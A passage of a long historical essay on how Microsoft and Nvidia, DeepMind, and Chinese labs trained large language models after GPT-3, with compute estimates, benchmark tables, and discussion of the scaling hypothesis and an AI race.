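The companies had prepared for it with software that combined the methods of splitting a model. In April 2021, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues reported in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that they had run training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 of Nvidia's newer A100 GPUs. They reached 502 petaflop/s, fast enough to train GPT-3 in a week or two. Microsoft Research and Stanford contributed to the work, which was again a test of speed.

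The final model ran on Selene, an Nvidia supercomputer with 4,480 A100s. Smith and colleagues counted 20 bytes per parameter instead of 16, because they also kept 32-bit copies of the gradients. The total was 10.6 terabytes, more than 130 A100s could hold even at 80 gigabytes each. They split every layer across the eight GPUs of one server and divided the 105 layers into 35 pipeline stages of three layers each. One copy of the model occupied 280 GPUs, each holding about 38 gigabytes of parameters, gradients and Adam's optimizer state, and data parallelism added more copies. DeepSpeed, the Microsoft library that includes ZeRO, handled the pipeline and data parallelism, while Megatron-LM split individual layers across GPUs.

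Adding GPUs brought diminishing returns. Each GPU did 126 trillion operations a second with 2,240 GPUs in use and 113 trillion with 3,360. Part of the loss probably came from the pipeline, because running more copies of the model leaves each copy fewer pieces of each batch, so its GPUs sit idle for a larger share of the time. At the measured speeds, the whole training run would have taken five to seven weeks.

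The final run came well after GPT-3 and started no earlier than January 2021, because the training data included a snapshot of the web from that month. Smith and colleagues also used the GPT-3 paper directly. They chose their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, by extending the trend in the rates that OpenAI had published. Although the software dates back to 2019, GPT-3 almost certainly influenced this model.

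#### Results

Smith and colleagues tested the model with few-shot prompting, mostly using the same number of examples as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The last column gives the best specialised system they listed for each task, which its makers had trained on examples of that task:

| Test | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 87.2% | None listed |
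| Yes/no questions on a text (BoolQ) | 77.5% | 84.8% | 91.4% |
| Difficult exam reading passages (RACE-h) | 46.8% | 47.9% | 91.4% |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 77.7% | 78.9% | 91.3% |
| What happens next (HellaSwag) | 79.3% | 82.4% | 93.9% |
| Everyday physical tasks (PiQA) | 82.3% | 83.2% | 90.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (ANLI) | 34.0% | 39.6% | 51.4% |
| Whether a word has the same meaning twice (WiC) | 55.3% | 58.5% | 77.9% |

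Megatron-Turing NLG scored higher than GPT-3 on all eight tests, but on half of them by little more than a percentage point. This is roughly what one would expect from the scaling laws. In OpenAI's formula, 2.7 times the compute lowers the loss by about 5 percent, although the two models were trained on different texts. Smith and colleagues also compared the model with DeepMind's Gopher, which was trained in 2020 and published in 2021. Megatron-Turing NLG scored slightly higher on four tests but far lower on the exam passages, where the two teams had used different prompts.

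HANS tests whether a model relies on the grammar of a sentence or just on shared words. "The banker forgot that the judge advised the professors" implies that the judge advised them, but replacing "forgot" with another verb can remove the implication. GPT-2 never did much better than guessing, however many examples it was given. Megatron-Turing NLG was also near chance without examples, but reached 73 percent with them. Smith and colleagues tested versions from earlier in its training and found that only the largest and best-trained models benefited from more than a few examples. The improvement was greatest when the examples resembled the test question, so they warned that prompting doesn't free a model from depending on familiar cases.

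#### A demonstration of hardware and software

Microsoft and Nvidia gave different reasons for building the model. Microsoft described the project as a collaboration "to further parallelize and optimize the training of very large AI models". Nvidia's otherwise almost identical post, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, gave the purpose as advancing the state of the art in language generation. The paper puts infrastructure first and expresses the hope of helping others train large models.

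The companies expected more scaling to work. They saw "seemingly no end in sight" to the improvement from larger models, and hoped that Megatron-Turing NLG would shape future products. But they also presented it as an example of what their software could do on supercomputers like Selene or Microsoft's Azure machines, and neither company presented it as a step towards general intelligence. Nvidia sells the chips in those machines, so it profits when other companies train large models, whether or not those models lead to general intelligence.

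The point at which training stopped is also consistent with the model being a demonstration. Smith and colleagues had 339 billion tokens of text and had planned for the learning rate to decline over 340 billion, but they stopped at 270 billion, which they called their target. A team trying to build the most capable model possible would have had some reason to continue.

Microsoft and Nvidia also did not prepare Megatron-Turing NLG for public use. Smith and colleagues took no measures against bias and found a lot of it in the model. For 78 percent of 323 occupations, the model gave a male word a higher probability than a female one. They wrote that nobody should deploy it in that state and offered it as a starting point for research on bias. There is little sign that either company built a product on it, and when Microsoft added chatbots to its products in 2023, it used OpenAI's technology.

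The Megatron-LM software lasted longer and was still used as a baseline in 2024. *MegaScale*, published that year, presents a system for training language models on more than 10,000 GPUs and compares its speed with Megatron-LM's on models of 175 billion and 530 billion parameters. The larger model has the dimensions of Megatron-Turing NLG.

Megatron-Turing NLG is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft was betting on general intelligence. The OpenAI deal is stronger evidence, because Microsoft funded a lab that openly had that goal. But its executives could have funded OpenAI without agreeing with it about where scaling would lead, simply because they feared that Google was ahead and thought OpenAI could help them catch up. Scott's email shows that he, at least, had that fear by June 2019.

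For people worried about a race, Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI was in some ways worse than an in-house project. OpenAI believed in scaling but, as Branwen noted, had less money than DeepMind. Microsoft supplied the money and the machine a year before anyone on LessWrong debated whether to keep quiet about scaling.

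## DeepMind's Gopher, trained in 2020 and published in 2021

By the end of 2020, DeepMind had trained Gopher, a dense language model with 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. DeepMind did not announce it until 8 December 2021, in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021).

Branwen wrote in July 2020 that DeepMind did not believe in scaling. On 26 October he added that no model except GPT-3 had passed 17 billion parameters. By then DeepMind was probably collecting Gopher's training text, and it began training the model within four weeks.

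### When the project began

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reported, as part of an estimate of Gopher's carbon emissions, that the training run took 920 hours in November and December 2020 in a Google data centre in Georgia. That is a little over 38 days, so training must have begun by 23 November to finish within the year.

DeepMind gathered the training text, called MassiveText, over several months of 2020. The copy of Wikipedia dates from October, and most of the web pages and all the computer code date from November. DeepMind was therefore still collecting about half of the text only weeks, perhaps days, before training began.

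One of Gopher's mistakes is consistent with training in 2020. When a user asked who had won the women's US Open in 2021, it named Naomi Osaka, the 2020 champion. The team rightly presented this as an example of confident error, but no text from 2020 could have contained the right answer.

DeepMind started training Gopher between five and six months after OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper. The decision to build such a large model is harder to date, but DeepMind probably fixed the plan for the final run after reading that paper, with a comparison in mind. It trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens, the same number OpenAI had used for GPT-3, though it could easily have chosen another number because MassiveText contains 2.35 trillion. Clark (2021) also called Gopher the lab's "response to GPT-3" in *Import AI 277*, a newsletter on AI research.

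Some of the work on Gopher may well have begun before the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020. DeepMind needed software to run one model across thousands of chips, a system for filtering billions of documents, and smaller models to test both. A lab starting from nothing would have struggled to do all this in under six months. Most likely, DeepMind already had people working on language models and gave them far more chips because of GPT-3. This is an inference from the dates and the design, and an insider's account could contradict it.

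Jones predicted in July 2020 that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger within months. DeepMind trained Gopher within that time, but the model was less than twice as large as GPT-3 in both parameters and compute.

### A familiar design on 4,096 chips

Rae and colleagues wrote that they had "taken a well established architecture and pushed model scale". Gopher is a transformer much like GPT-2, with two small changes. One simplifies how the network rescales numbers between operations. The other describes each token's position relative to other tokens, so the model can handle longer passages than it was trained on. By the 6ND formula, training took

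6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP

which is 1.6 times GPT-3's total. The team's own figure is higher, at 6.31 × 10²³, because it includes recomputing intermediate results to save memory, which the team said adds 33 percent. Removing that leaves 4.7 × 10²³, slightly less than the formula gives. The GPT-3 total doesn't include any repeated arithmetic, so the fair ratio is about 1.5 or 1.6.

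The hardware figures are consistent with this. DeepMind used 4,096 TPUv3 chips, which at full speed could have done 1.67 × 10²⁴ operations in 920 hours. To finish training in that time, they would have had to run at 38 percent of full speed, counting the repeated work. Google later reached 56.5 percent when training LaMDA, but with only a quarter as many chips.

Gopher needed four pods of 1,024 chips each, while Meena had needed only one. DeepMind linked the four pods with a pipeline like the one Microsoft and Nvidia later used. Unlike Google Brain, which had a market in chips, DeepMind seems to have organised the project from the top down. Rae and colleagues credited six people with project management and three with managing resources.

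DeepMind made at least one serious mistake in training Gopher. It stored the parameters only as 16-bit numbers, while Microsoft and Nvidia also kept 32-bit copies to record small adjustments. DeepMind's team rounded up or down at random, in proportions that should make the errors cancel out. Later tests on a 417-million-parameter model showed that this did not fully work. In Gopher, many parameters had stayed the same for many steps, which made the model worse. The team could have run the tests on a small model first, so the mistake may be a sign of haste.

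The team took more care over the text:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages gathered by DeepMind | 506 billion | 48% |
| Books | 560 billion | 27% |
| News | 676 billion | 10% |
| C4, an existing collection of web pages | 182 billion | 10% |
| Computer code | 422 billion | 3% |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 2% |

The researchers chose the shares by testing which mixture gave the best results. They also removed repetitive pages, near-duplicates and documents that overlapped with their tests, and found that successive stages of filtering improved the models. Books got a larger share than in GPT-3's training, where they made up 16 percent. Wikipedia was the only source small enough that the model went through it more than once.

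### What the extra size achieved

DeepMind tested Gopher on 152 tasks. Gopher beat the best published result from another language model on 100 of the 124 tasks that had one. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it scored 60 percent, compared with 43.9 for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8 for human experts.

These gains did not all come from size, since DeepMind had also prepared better text. To measure the effect of size alone, the team trained five smaller models, the smallest with 44 million parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. Four of the six models compare as follows. RACE is a set of reading passages from school exams with four possible answers to each question, so guessing scores about 25 percent. Winogender tests whether a model can tell who a pronoun refers to:

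| Parameters | Compute relative to GPT-3 | High-school passages (RACE-h) | Middle-school passages (RACE-m) | Pronouns (Winogender) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 million | 0.2% | 27.2% | 26.2% | 54.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.8% | 26.0% | 25.0% | 55.8% |
| 7.1 billion | 4% | 30.6% | 31.8% | 59.3% |
| 280 billion | 160% | 71.6% | 75.1% | 71.4% |

GPT-3 had scored 46.8 percent on the high-school passages and 58.1 percent on the middle-school ones. Crowd workers averaged 69.4 percent on the high-school passages, slightly below Gopher, though the best specialised system reached 90.5 percent.

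The three smaller models did little better than guessing on these passages. A lab that had stopped at 7 billion parameters would have concluded that size hardly helps with reading comprehension. This makes it hard to decide whether to pay for a larger model, because the loss may improve smoothly with size while smaller models show little sign of a useful ability that a larger one would have. DeepMind trained no models between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so its results don't show where the improvement began or whether it was sudden.

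Size helped much less with mathematics, logic and common sense. Gopher did worse than a smaller model on abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. Across all 152 tasks, it beat the best smaller model by more than a quarter on 79 and by less on 57, and it showed no improvement on the other 16. Rae and colleagues thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning, but they left open the possibility that new reasoning abilities would appear in larger models.

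In fact-checking tests with no evidence to consult, larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling false claims from those that nobody could settle. The researchers took this to mean that larger models knew more facts without understanding misinformation more deeply. Google's Switch Transformer had shown a similar pattern, with larger gains in knowledge than in reasoning.

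DeepMind also found that a large general model could be a passable chatbot without special training, whereas Google had trained Meena for this on 40 billion words of conversation. When DeepMind gave Gopher a written description of a polite, knowledgeable assistant and the opening of a conversation, it continued in that role fairly well. DeepMind then trained a second version on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue, but in 1,400 comparisons, people preferred it to the prompted version half the time. Both versions could still confidently state falsehoods.

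### The weak scaling hypothesis

Branwen described DeepMind as holding a "weak scaling hypothesis". On this view, general intelligence will need a lot of compute, but researchers still have to invent the right algorithms, roughly one for each module of the brain. Compute mainly helps them search for those algorithms. The strong scaling hypothesis is that scale alone is enough to produce general intelligence.

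Hassabis has since confirmed much of this description. Sebastian Mallaby interviewed him over almost three years for a biography, and UX Magazine's *The Infinity Machine* reprints part of a chapter on language. In his founding business plan for DeepMind, Hassabis rejected the idea that "language is intelligence expressed". He believed that a machine had to act in the world, or in a simulation of it, to learn what words refer to. He used to ask himself how much someone would know after reading all of Wikipedia. He thought they would know quite a lot, but probably not what a glass weighs or that it will smash if dropped.

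He also thought human life was too varied for any amount of text to cover, and would have expected a model trained on the whole internet to fall many orders of magnitude short of understanding civilisation. He told Mallaby that he had misjudged the first point and that the second had surprised him. These admissions don't flatter him, so they are probably sincere. But he made them after ChatGPT, and the chapter does not say when he changed his mind. He could still have had these doubts in November 2020 and let his staff train Gopher anyway.

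Hassabis's scientific training pointed the same way. His doctoral research found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is needed for memory, also had trouble imagining new experiences. According to tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of Mallaby's book, he concluded from this that AI should be designed to build a model of the world and simulate possible futures in it. Predicting the next word in a web page doesn't obviously require either. The publisher's description of Mallaby's *The infinity machine* (2026) adds that DeepMind never saw large language models as the only route to general intelligence.

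A former DeepMind employee gave a more organisational explanation in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay written after ChatGPT came out. DeepMind had made its name by solving problems with a clear score, such as Go and protein folding, and publishing the results in leading journals. GPT-3 had no clear score to aim for. Nobody knew in advance how much training the model would need before it could count, and question-answering tests didn't measure much of what made it striking. A lab that judged itself by prestigious papers was unlikely to risk a large budget on it. DeepMind's other work at the time fits this description. In November 2020, while DeepMind was training Gopher, its AlphaFold 2 system won an international protein structure prediction contest, where the judges could compare every answer with a measured structure.

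But the essay's question is why DeepMind did not build such a model first. By November 2020, OpenAI had already taken the greatest risk, and DeepMind could copy a method that worked. DeepMind also made the project look more like its usual research by testing Gopher on 152 tasks.

Evidence also suggests that DeepMind was less committed to the brain-module approach than Branwen thought. Shane Legg, another of its founders, had studied under Marcus Hutter, who proposed a mathematical definition of a perfectly intelligent agent. Hutter's definition combines decision theory with a method for learning any pattern that a computer could generate. In this tradition, predicting data well is central to intelligence.

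Prediction is closely related to compression. If a model gives the actual next token a probability p, a computer can store that token in about

−log₂(p) bits

so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. A model that predicts text better can therefore compress it into less space. Rae and colleagues cited Legg and Hutter on the link between compression and intelligence. They also opened their paper by claiming that "Natural language communication is core to intelligence", which is hard to square with the original business plan. Hassabis is one of the paper's 80 authors.

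Demis Hassabis's name on the Gopher paper is weak evidence, since he ran the lab and the contribution list names him as one of nine research advisors. It does show that he was willing to support the project publicly by late 2021. DeepMind's decision to use 4,096 chips for more than five weeks is stronger evidence, because the lab made it when language models were less fashionable.

DeepMind's researchers had also seen scale work in their own game-playing programs, which gave them some reason to expect it to work in language. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen cites two of these programs, AlphaZero and MuZero, as examples. He also quotes Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher, who said of networks learning how to learn without anyone designing them to that "it's something that just happens".

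Even so, the Gopher paper is much closer to the weak hypothesis than to the strong one. It describes language models as an "ingredient" of intelligence and predicts that more efficient architectures will replace the transformers used for Gopher. DeepMind was also clearly still looking for better algorithms. On the day it announced Gopher, it published RETRO, a model that looks up relevant passages in a huge database while predicting text. With only 7 billion parameters, RETRO predicted text about as well as GPT-3 and took less than a tenth as much compute to train. Readers in the LessWrong thread *DeepMind's Gopher more powerful than GPT-3* suspected that part of the improvement came from near-copies of the test passages in the database.

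The researchers gave safety as a central motivation for Gopher. They argued that a system meant to do what people want must be able to discuss what they want in detail, including in difficult cases. Some proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on this ability, such as having two systems debate a question in front of a human judge. Someone could want a very capable language model for safety research without believing that scale alone leads to general intelligence.

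Branwen was therefore largely right about what Hassabis believed, but much less accurate about what DeepMind would do. He had expected DeepMind to spend heavily on designs like GPT-3, and Gopher fits that description, but he wrongly thought the lab was in no hurry. If a lab that held the weak hypothesis could train a model larger than GPT-3 within seven months of seeing it, then holding that hypothesis did little to slow the competition that worried people on LessWrong.

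### A year without an announcement

DeepMind took about a year to publish Gopher after training it, whereas Google had published Meena in less than two months. Much of that year went into research that outsiders would want to see. Several of the tests had not been finished when training ended, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. The team also studied bias and abusive language, and colleagues wrote a separate paper on the risks of language models. DeepMind's publishing habits may also have contributed to the delay. Its AlphaFold 2 paper came out in July 2021, eight months after the CASP14 protein-folding contest.

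All the tests together took less than 1 percent as much computation as the training, so a shortage of computing power can't have delayed publication. DeepMind could also have announced the model early and published the test results later, as Microsoft and Nvidia did with Megatron-Turing NLG.

DeepMind may have waited to publish out of caution. Gopher finished training in the same month that Timnit Gebru left Google over a paper criticising large language models, and DeepMind, as a sister company, would have had good reason to study the harms of an even larger model thoroughly before presenting it. DeepMind may also have wanted to keep a useful result from competitors, though nothing in the Gopher paper directly supports this. Even after the announcement, DeepMind kept the model for its own researchers.

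DeepMind finished training Gopher before Microsoft and Nvidia started the final training run for their 530-billion-parameter model, which began in January 2021 at the earliest. But the two companies announced their model in October 2021, two months before DeepMind announced Gopher, so the delay made DeepMind look behind to people outside the lab.

The delay in publishing Gopher also made forecasts less accurate. In September 2021, 73 people on a forecasting site predicted how well the best AI system would do on MMLU in later years. Their average forecast was 57.1 percent for June 2022 and 63.4 percent for June 2023. On a straight line between those two forecasts, the best system would reach Gopher's score of 60 percent around the end of 2022, but Gopher had existed since December 2020. Whether or not DeepMind had run MMLU on it by September 2021, the forecasters were about two years too late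 because they could not see the best existing model.

One reader in the LessWrong thread noticed the training date and said that if DeepMind and OpenAI had trained their models close together, the difference in performance looked like a sudden jump in efficiency. Another replied that a single pair of models is a poor measure of progress. If DeepMind had released Gopher a day before GPT-3, GPT-3 would not have set a record, and progress would have looked slower. The publication dates are more than 18 months apart, but DeepMind finished Gopher about seven months after the GPT-3 paper, so the pace of progress looks quite different depending on which interval one uses.

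This is also the main weakness in Branwen's argument from missing models. In October 2020 he challenged readers to name another large dense model, and they couldn't. Two months later Gopher would have been a correct answer, but only people at DeepMind and a few at Google knew about it. Rae and colleagues listed three Google employees among those who had worked on running the chips efficiently. Readers outside those companies had to wait another year to learn of Gopher, during which the lack of a published model seemed to confirm that DeepMind was not interested in scaling.

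### Chinchilla

DeepMind followed Gopher in March 2022 with Chinchilla, which has only 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla came from a study of how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. In its 2020 work on scaling laws, OpenAI had recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. Gopher was larger but was trained on the same number of tokens, so it had only 1.1 per parameter.

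DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, according to tianpan.co. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula for training compute gives

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

so with a hundred times the compute, a lab should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. For Gopher's 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP, the best size works out at about 65 billion parameters, trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. By this rule Gopher was more than four times too large.

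To test the rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens with roughly the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 7.5 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU and also outperformed GPT-3. Because it was smaller, it also needed less computation to generate each reply. DeepMind's MassiveText dataset already contained 2.35 trillion tokens when it trained Gopher in 2020, but it followed OpenAI's recipe and used about an eighth of them.

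Chinchilla is better evidence than Gopher that DeepMind had come to take scaling seriously. A lab might train one giant model to keep up with a competitor, but training hundreds of models to learn how to allocate compute makes most sense if the lab expects to use much more of it. The work also suited DeepMind's preference for understanding a method over enlarging it, so Hassabis could support it while still believing that general intelligence would need new ideas as well.

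## Huawei's PanGu-alpha and the Beijing Academy's Wu Dao

In April 2021 a Chinese team presented PanGu-α, a dense language model with 207 billion parameters. It seems to have been the first published dense model larger than GPT-3, since DeepMind had not yet announced Gopher. In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0. Its largest model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3.

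These parameter counts made China look further ahead than it was. Training PanGu-α probably took about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, and BAAI never published enough about its largest model for anyone to estimate its total training compute. But the researchers wrote openly about what had prompted their work, which makes these projects useful for judging whether GPT-3 set off a race.

### CPM, a small Chinese GPT-3

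On 1 December 2020, researchers at Tsinghua University and BAAI released CPM (Chinese Pre-trained Language Model). It has 2.6 billion parameters and was, to its makers' knowledge, the largest Chinese language model. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020) explained in *CPM* that they built it because GPT-3 was hard to use for Chinese, as about 93 percent of its training text was English, and because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's parameters. The CPM team released its own parameters and code.

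The team trained CPM on 100 gigabytes of encyclopedia entries, web pages, stories, news and dialogue. Training ran for 20,000 steps, each on 3,072 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 63 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that required 9.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 0.3 percent of GPT-3's compute. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a study of 26 large Chinese models, gives a lower estimate of 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training took two weeks on 64 GPUs, so it must have started by the middle of November 2020. DeepMind began training Gopher, a model about a hundred times larger, the same month.

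Zhang and colleagues also trained versions with 109 million and 334 million parameters to see whether size helped. In one test, the models had to choose which of ten Chinese idioms belonged in a gap. Without any training on the task, the three versions chose correctly 43, 52 and 69 percent of the time. When sorting news headlines by topic, the two smaller versions scored 63 and 62 percent, and the largest scored 70. The team concluded that "the magic of the model size is not linear" and appears only beyond some boundary. Three models are too few to show where such a boundary lies, but the results gave the researchers a reason to want a larger model.

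### How the PanGu-α team built its model

A joint team led by Peng Cheng Laboratory (PCNL), a state-sponsored institute in Shenzhen, developed PanGu-α with Huawei and Peking University as partners, according to PCNL's project page, *PanGu-α Introduction*. People usually call it Huawei's model, as in VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3*. Huawei made the Ascend 910 chips and MindSpore, the software for building and training the model, and the team trained it on the laboratory's Cloud Brain II computing platform.

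Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *PanGu-α*, wrote that they chose the same kind of transformer as GPT-3, based on that model and their own early experiments. Their one addition was a final layer that uses the next token's position to gather relevant information from the layers below.

Existing Chinese text collections held at most about 300 gigabytes, which the team considered too little for a model of this size. It gathered nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and filtered it down to 1.1 terabytes, or about 250 billion tokens. About two thirds came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and more than a quarter came from e-books. The team discarded web pages with less than 60 percent Chinese characters, along with advertisements and near-duplicates. It also removed documents containing more than three words from its list of 724 "sensitive words". The newest web pages date from December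 2020, so the team can't have finished the corpus before then.

The largest version takes up about 750 gigabytes, while a typical chip of the time had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. The team used 2,048 chips and split the model much as Microsoft and Nvidia later split Megatron-Turing NLG. It divided the 64 layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each stage across the eight chips of one server. One copy of the model therefore needed 128 chips, and the cluster held 16 copies. As with Google's GShard, a programmer only had to mark how to divide the arrays.

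#### Few-shot results

The team tested few-shot prompting on versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. CPM is a natural comparison for the smaller one because it is the same size. All three models saw a few worked examples of each task:

| Test | CPM, 2.6 billion | PanGu-α, 2.6 billion | PanGu-α, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with no text to consult (WebQA) | 12.2 | 33.8 | 41.2 |
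| Questions about a passage (CMRC2018) | 14.6 | 23.2 | 29.2 |
| Choosing an idiom (ChID) | 66.8 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Sorting news headlines (TNEWS) | 70.2 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (CMNLI) | 49.3 | 51.2 | 46.2 |

The first two rows show how closely the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, and the others show the percentage correct. The smaller PanGu-α did better than CPM on most of the 16 tests they shared, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to larger and more varied training data. The 13-billion-parameter version was much better than the 2.6-billion-parameter one at answering questions, but worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

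Zeng and colleagues gave no such scores for the 207-billion-parameter version, although that version attracted the attention. They published its loss, its perplexity on held-out web pages, and samples of its poems, summaries, dialogue and fiction. They judged roughly 90 percent of its output in these genres acceptable to people. VentureBeat noted that some of its longer answers were irrelevant, repetitive or illogical. PCNL explained that running the full model was slow and laborious because it needed 64 chips instead of eight, and that the team was still working on the evaluation.

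The release was also incomplete. In *鹏程·盘古* (the model's Chinese name), Zeng, Su and colleagues (2022) called PanGu-alpha the world's first fully open-source Chinese language model with 200 billion parameters. But the project page has download links only for the two smaller versions, and its entry for the largest is blank.

### How many tokens?

The usual figure for the largest version is 40 billion tokens, which comes from the axis of a chart in Zeng and colleagues' paper. VentureBeat used it when the model came out, and Ding and Xiao repeated it. With that figure, training took

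6 × (2.07 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹⁰) = 4.97 × 10²² FLOP

or 16 percent of GPT-3's total. Ding and Xiao's own estimates are a little higher and don't quite agree with each other. Their table gives 5.83 × 10²² and their text gives 796 petaflop/s-days, which is 6.9 × 10²². Even the higher one is only 22 percent of GPT-3's compute.

The paper also contains a training schedule that doesn't fit. It lists 130,000 steps of 2,048 passages and another 130,000 steps of 1,024 passages, with 1,024 tokens in each passage, for a total of 409 billion tokens. If the team completed this schedule, it used 1.6 times GPT-3's compute, as much as DeepMind used for Gopher. Another table lists how many times the model went through each part of the corpus, which implies about 320 billion tokens. Both tables might describe a plan that the team didn't finish.

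I think the largest version of PanGu-alpha was much more likely trained on 40 billion tokens than on 409 billion, because it predicted text only slightly better than the 13-billion-parameter version. Its perplexity was 15.6 and the smaller version's was 17.7, which correspond to losses of 2.75 and 2.87, a difference of about 4 percent. According to the published schedule, the smaller version was trained on 88 billion tokens, which took 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. From those figures, OpenAI's formula predicts that the larger version's loss would be 9 percent lower with 40 billion tokens and 19 percent lower with 409 billion.

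The formula is only a rough guide, since OpenAI fitted it to English text and the two versions were trained on different mixtures of text. But that difference should have helped the larger version, because most of its training text came from the same web archive as the test text. The team also acknowledged that the losses were still falling at the end of training and that its models were "still under-trained".

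#### What undertraining means

A model is undertrained when it has seen too little text for its size. If training stops early, a large model hasn't learned much of what it has room for, and a smaller model could have used the same compute to learn from more text. The number of tokens per parameter gives a quick comparison:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
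| PanGu-α | 207 billion | About 40 billion | 0.2 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 20 |

DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling rule implies that the best model for PanGu-α's compute would have had about 20 billion parameters, trained on about 400 billion tokens. So PanGu-α was ten times too large for its compute, a far worse mismatch than Gopher's.

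The PanGu-α team couldn't have known this rule, which DeepMind published eleven months later, and OpenAI's earlier advice had favoured larger models over more text. But OpenAI had trained the smaller GPT-3 on more than seven times as many tokens. The PanGu-α team had also prepared 250 billion tokens, and a run of 40 billion would have used less than a sixth of them.

Ding and Xiao took the early stop as a sign that a lack of compute was holding some Chinese models back. Their other example, Alibaba's PLUG, supports this better. Alibaba planned to train the 27-billion-parameter language model for 120 days on 128 GPUs but cut the training to 35 days.

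A shortage of chips is a less convincing explanation for PanGu-α's short training run. According to VentureBeat, each of its 2,048 chips could do up to 256 trillion operations a second. At a third of that speed, the cluster would have processed 40 billion tokens in a little over three days, and GPT-3's 300 billion in about 25. Zeng and colleagues also wrote that they moved half the chips to other experiments partway through. Perhaps the new chips and software ran at well below a third of their top speed, or perhaps the team mostly wanted to prove it could handle a model this large and saw less value in finishing the training.

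PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3. It used about three times as much compute as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, but less than half as much as Meena, a chatbot that Google had trained 16 months earlier.

### Wu Dao

BAAI opened in November 2018 as a nonprofit sponsored by China's science ministry and the Beijing city government. It brings together academics from Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and leaders from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance. Ding and Xiao described it as apparently China's most ambitious initiative explicitly aimed at artificial general intelligence. That aim made it more like OpenAI than like Google Brain or Microsoft's Turing team. A 2021 paper on WenLan 2.0, one of BAAI's models, has "general intelligence" in its title.

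The Chinese government had traditionally funded research through grants from a national science foundation. Ding and Xiao thought that institutes like BAAI, which pool money and people from government, universities and companies, might suit large models better because such models are expensive to train. Such an institute could in principle avoid the bargaining over chips that had held back Google Brain.

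Wu Dao is the name of a whole series of models. BAAI presented Wu Dao 1.0 in March 2021, with CPM as one of its parts, and Wu Dao 2.0 in June. The compute figures here are based on Ding and Xiao's estimates:

| Model | Date | What it works with | Parameters | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | December 2020 | Chinese text | 2.6 billion, dense | 0.2% |
| WenLan 1.0 | March 2021 | Images and text | 1 billion | 2% |
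| GLM | March 2021 | Text | 11.3 billion | Uncertain |
| M6 | March 2021 | Images and text | 100 billion, sparse | Not known |
| CogView | May 2021 | Making images from text | 4 billion | 9% |
| CPM-2 | June 2021 | Chinese and English text | 11 billion dense, 198 billion sparse | Not known |
| Largest Wu Dao 2.0 model | June 2021 | No paper describes it | 1,750 billion, sparse | Not known |

Ding and Xiao's estimate for GLM is uncertain because it would mean that an 11.3-billion-parameter model was trained on fewer than 2 billion tokens. The estimate is probably for a smaller version. Of the Wu Dao models whose compute they estimated, the one that used the most is an image generator, and even it used far less than GPT-3.

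#### FastMoE

The 1.75-trillion-parameter model was a mixture of experts, so its size is a poor guide to how much compute it used. Three months earlier, researchers at Tsinghua, BAAI and a start-up called Recurrent AI had published software for training such models. In *FastMoE*, He, Qiu and colleagues (2021) complained that the only existing system able to handle a trillion parameters depended on Google's own chips and software. Their system worked on ordinary GPUs with PyTorch, a widely used free machine learning library. Anyone already using Nvidia's Megatron-LM could convert a model to a mixture of experts with two lines of code.

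A paper by He and colleagues cited OpenAI's scaling laws as proof that enlarging a model was one of the simplest and most effective ways to improve it. It also presented GPT-3, GShard and Switch Transformer as steps in a rapid increase in model size. BAAI's researchers had therefore learned from Google's published papers on sparse models as well as from OpenAI's papers.

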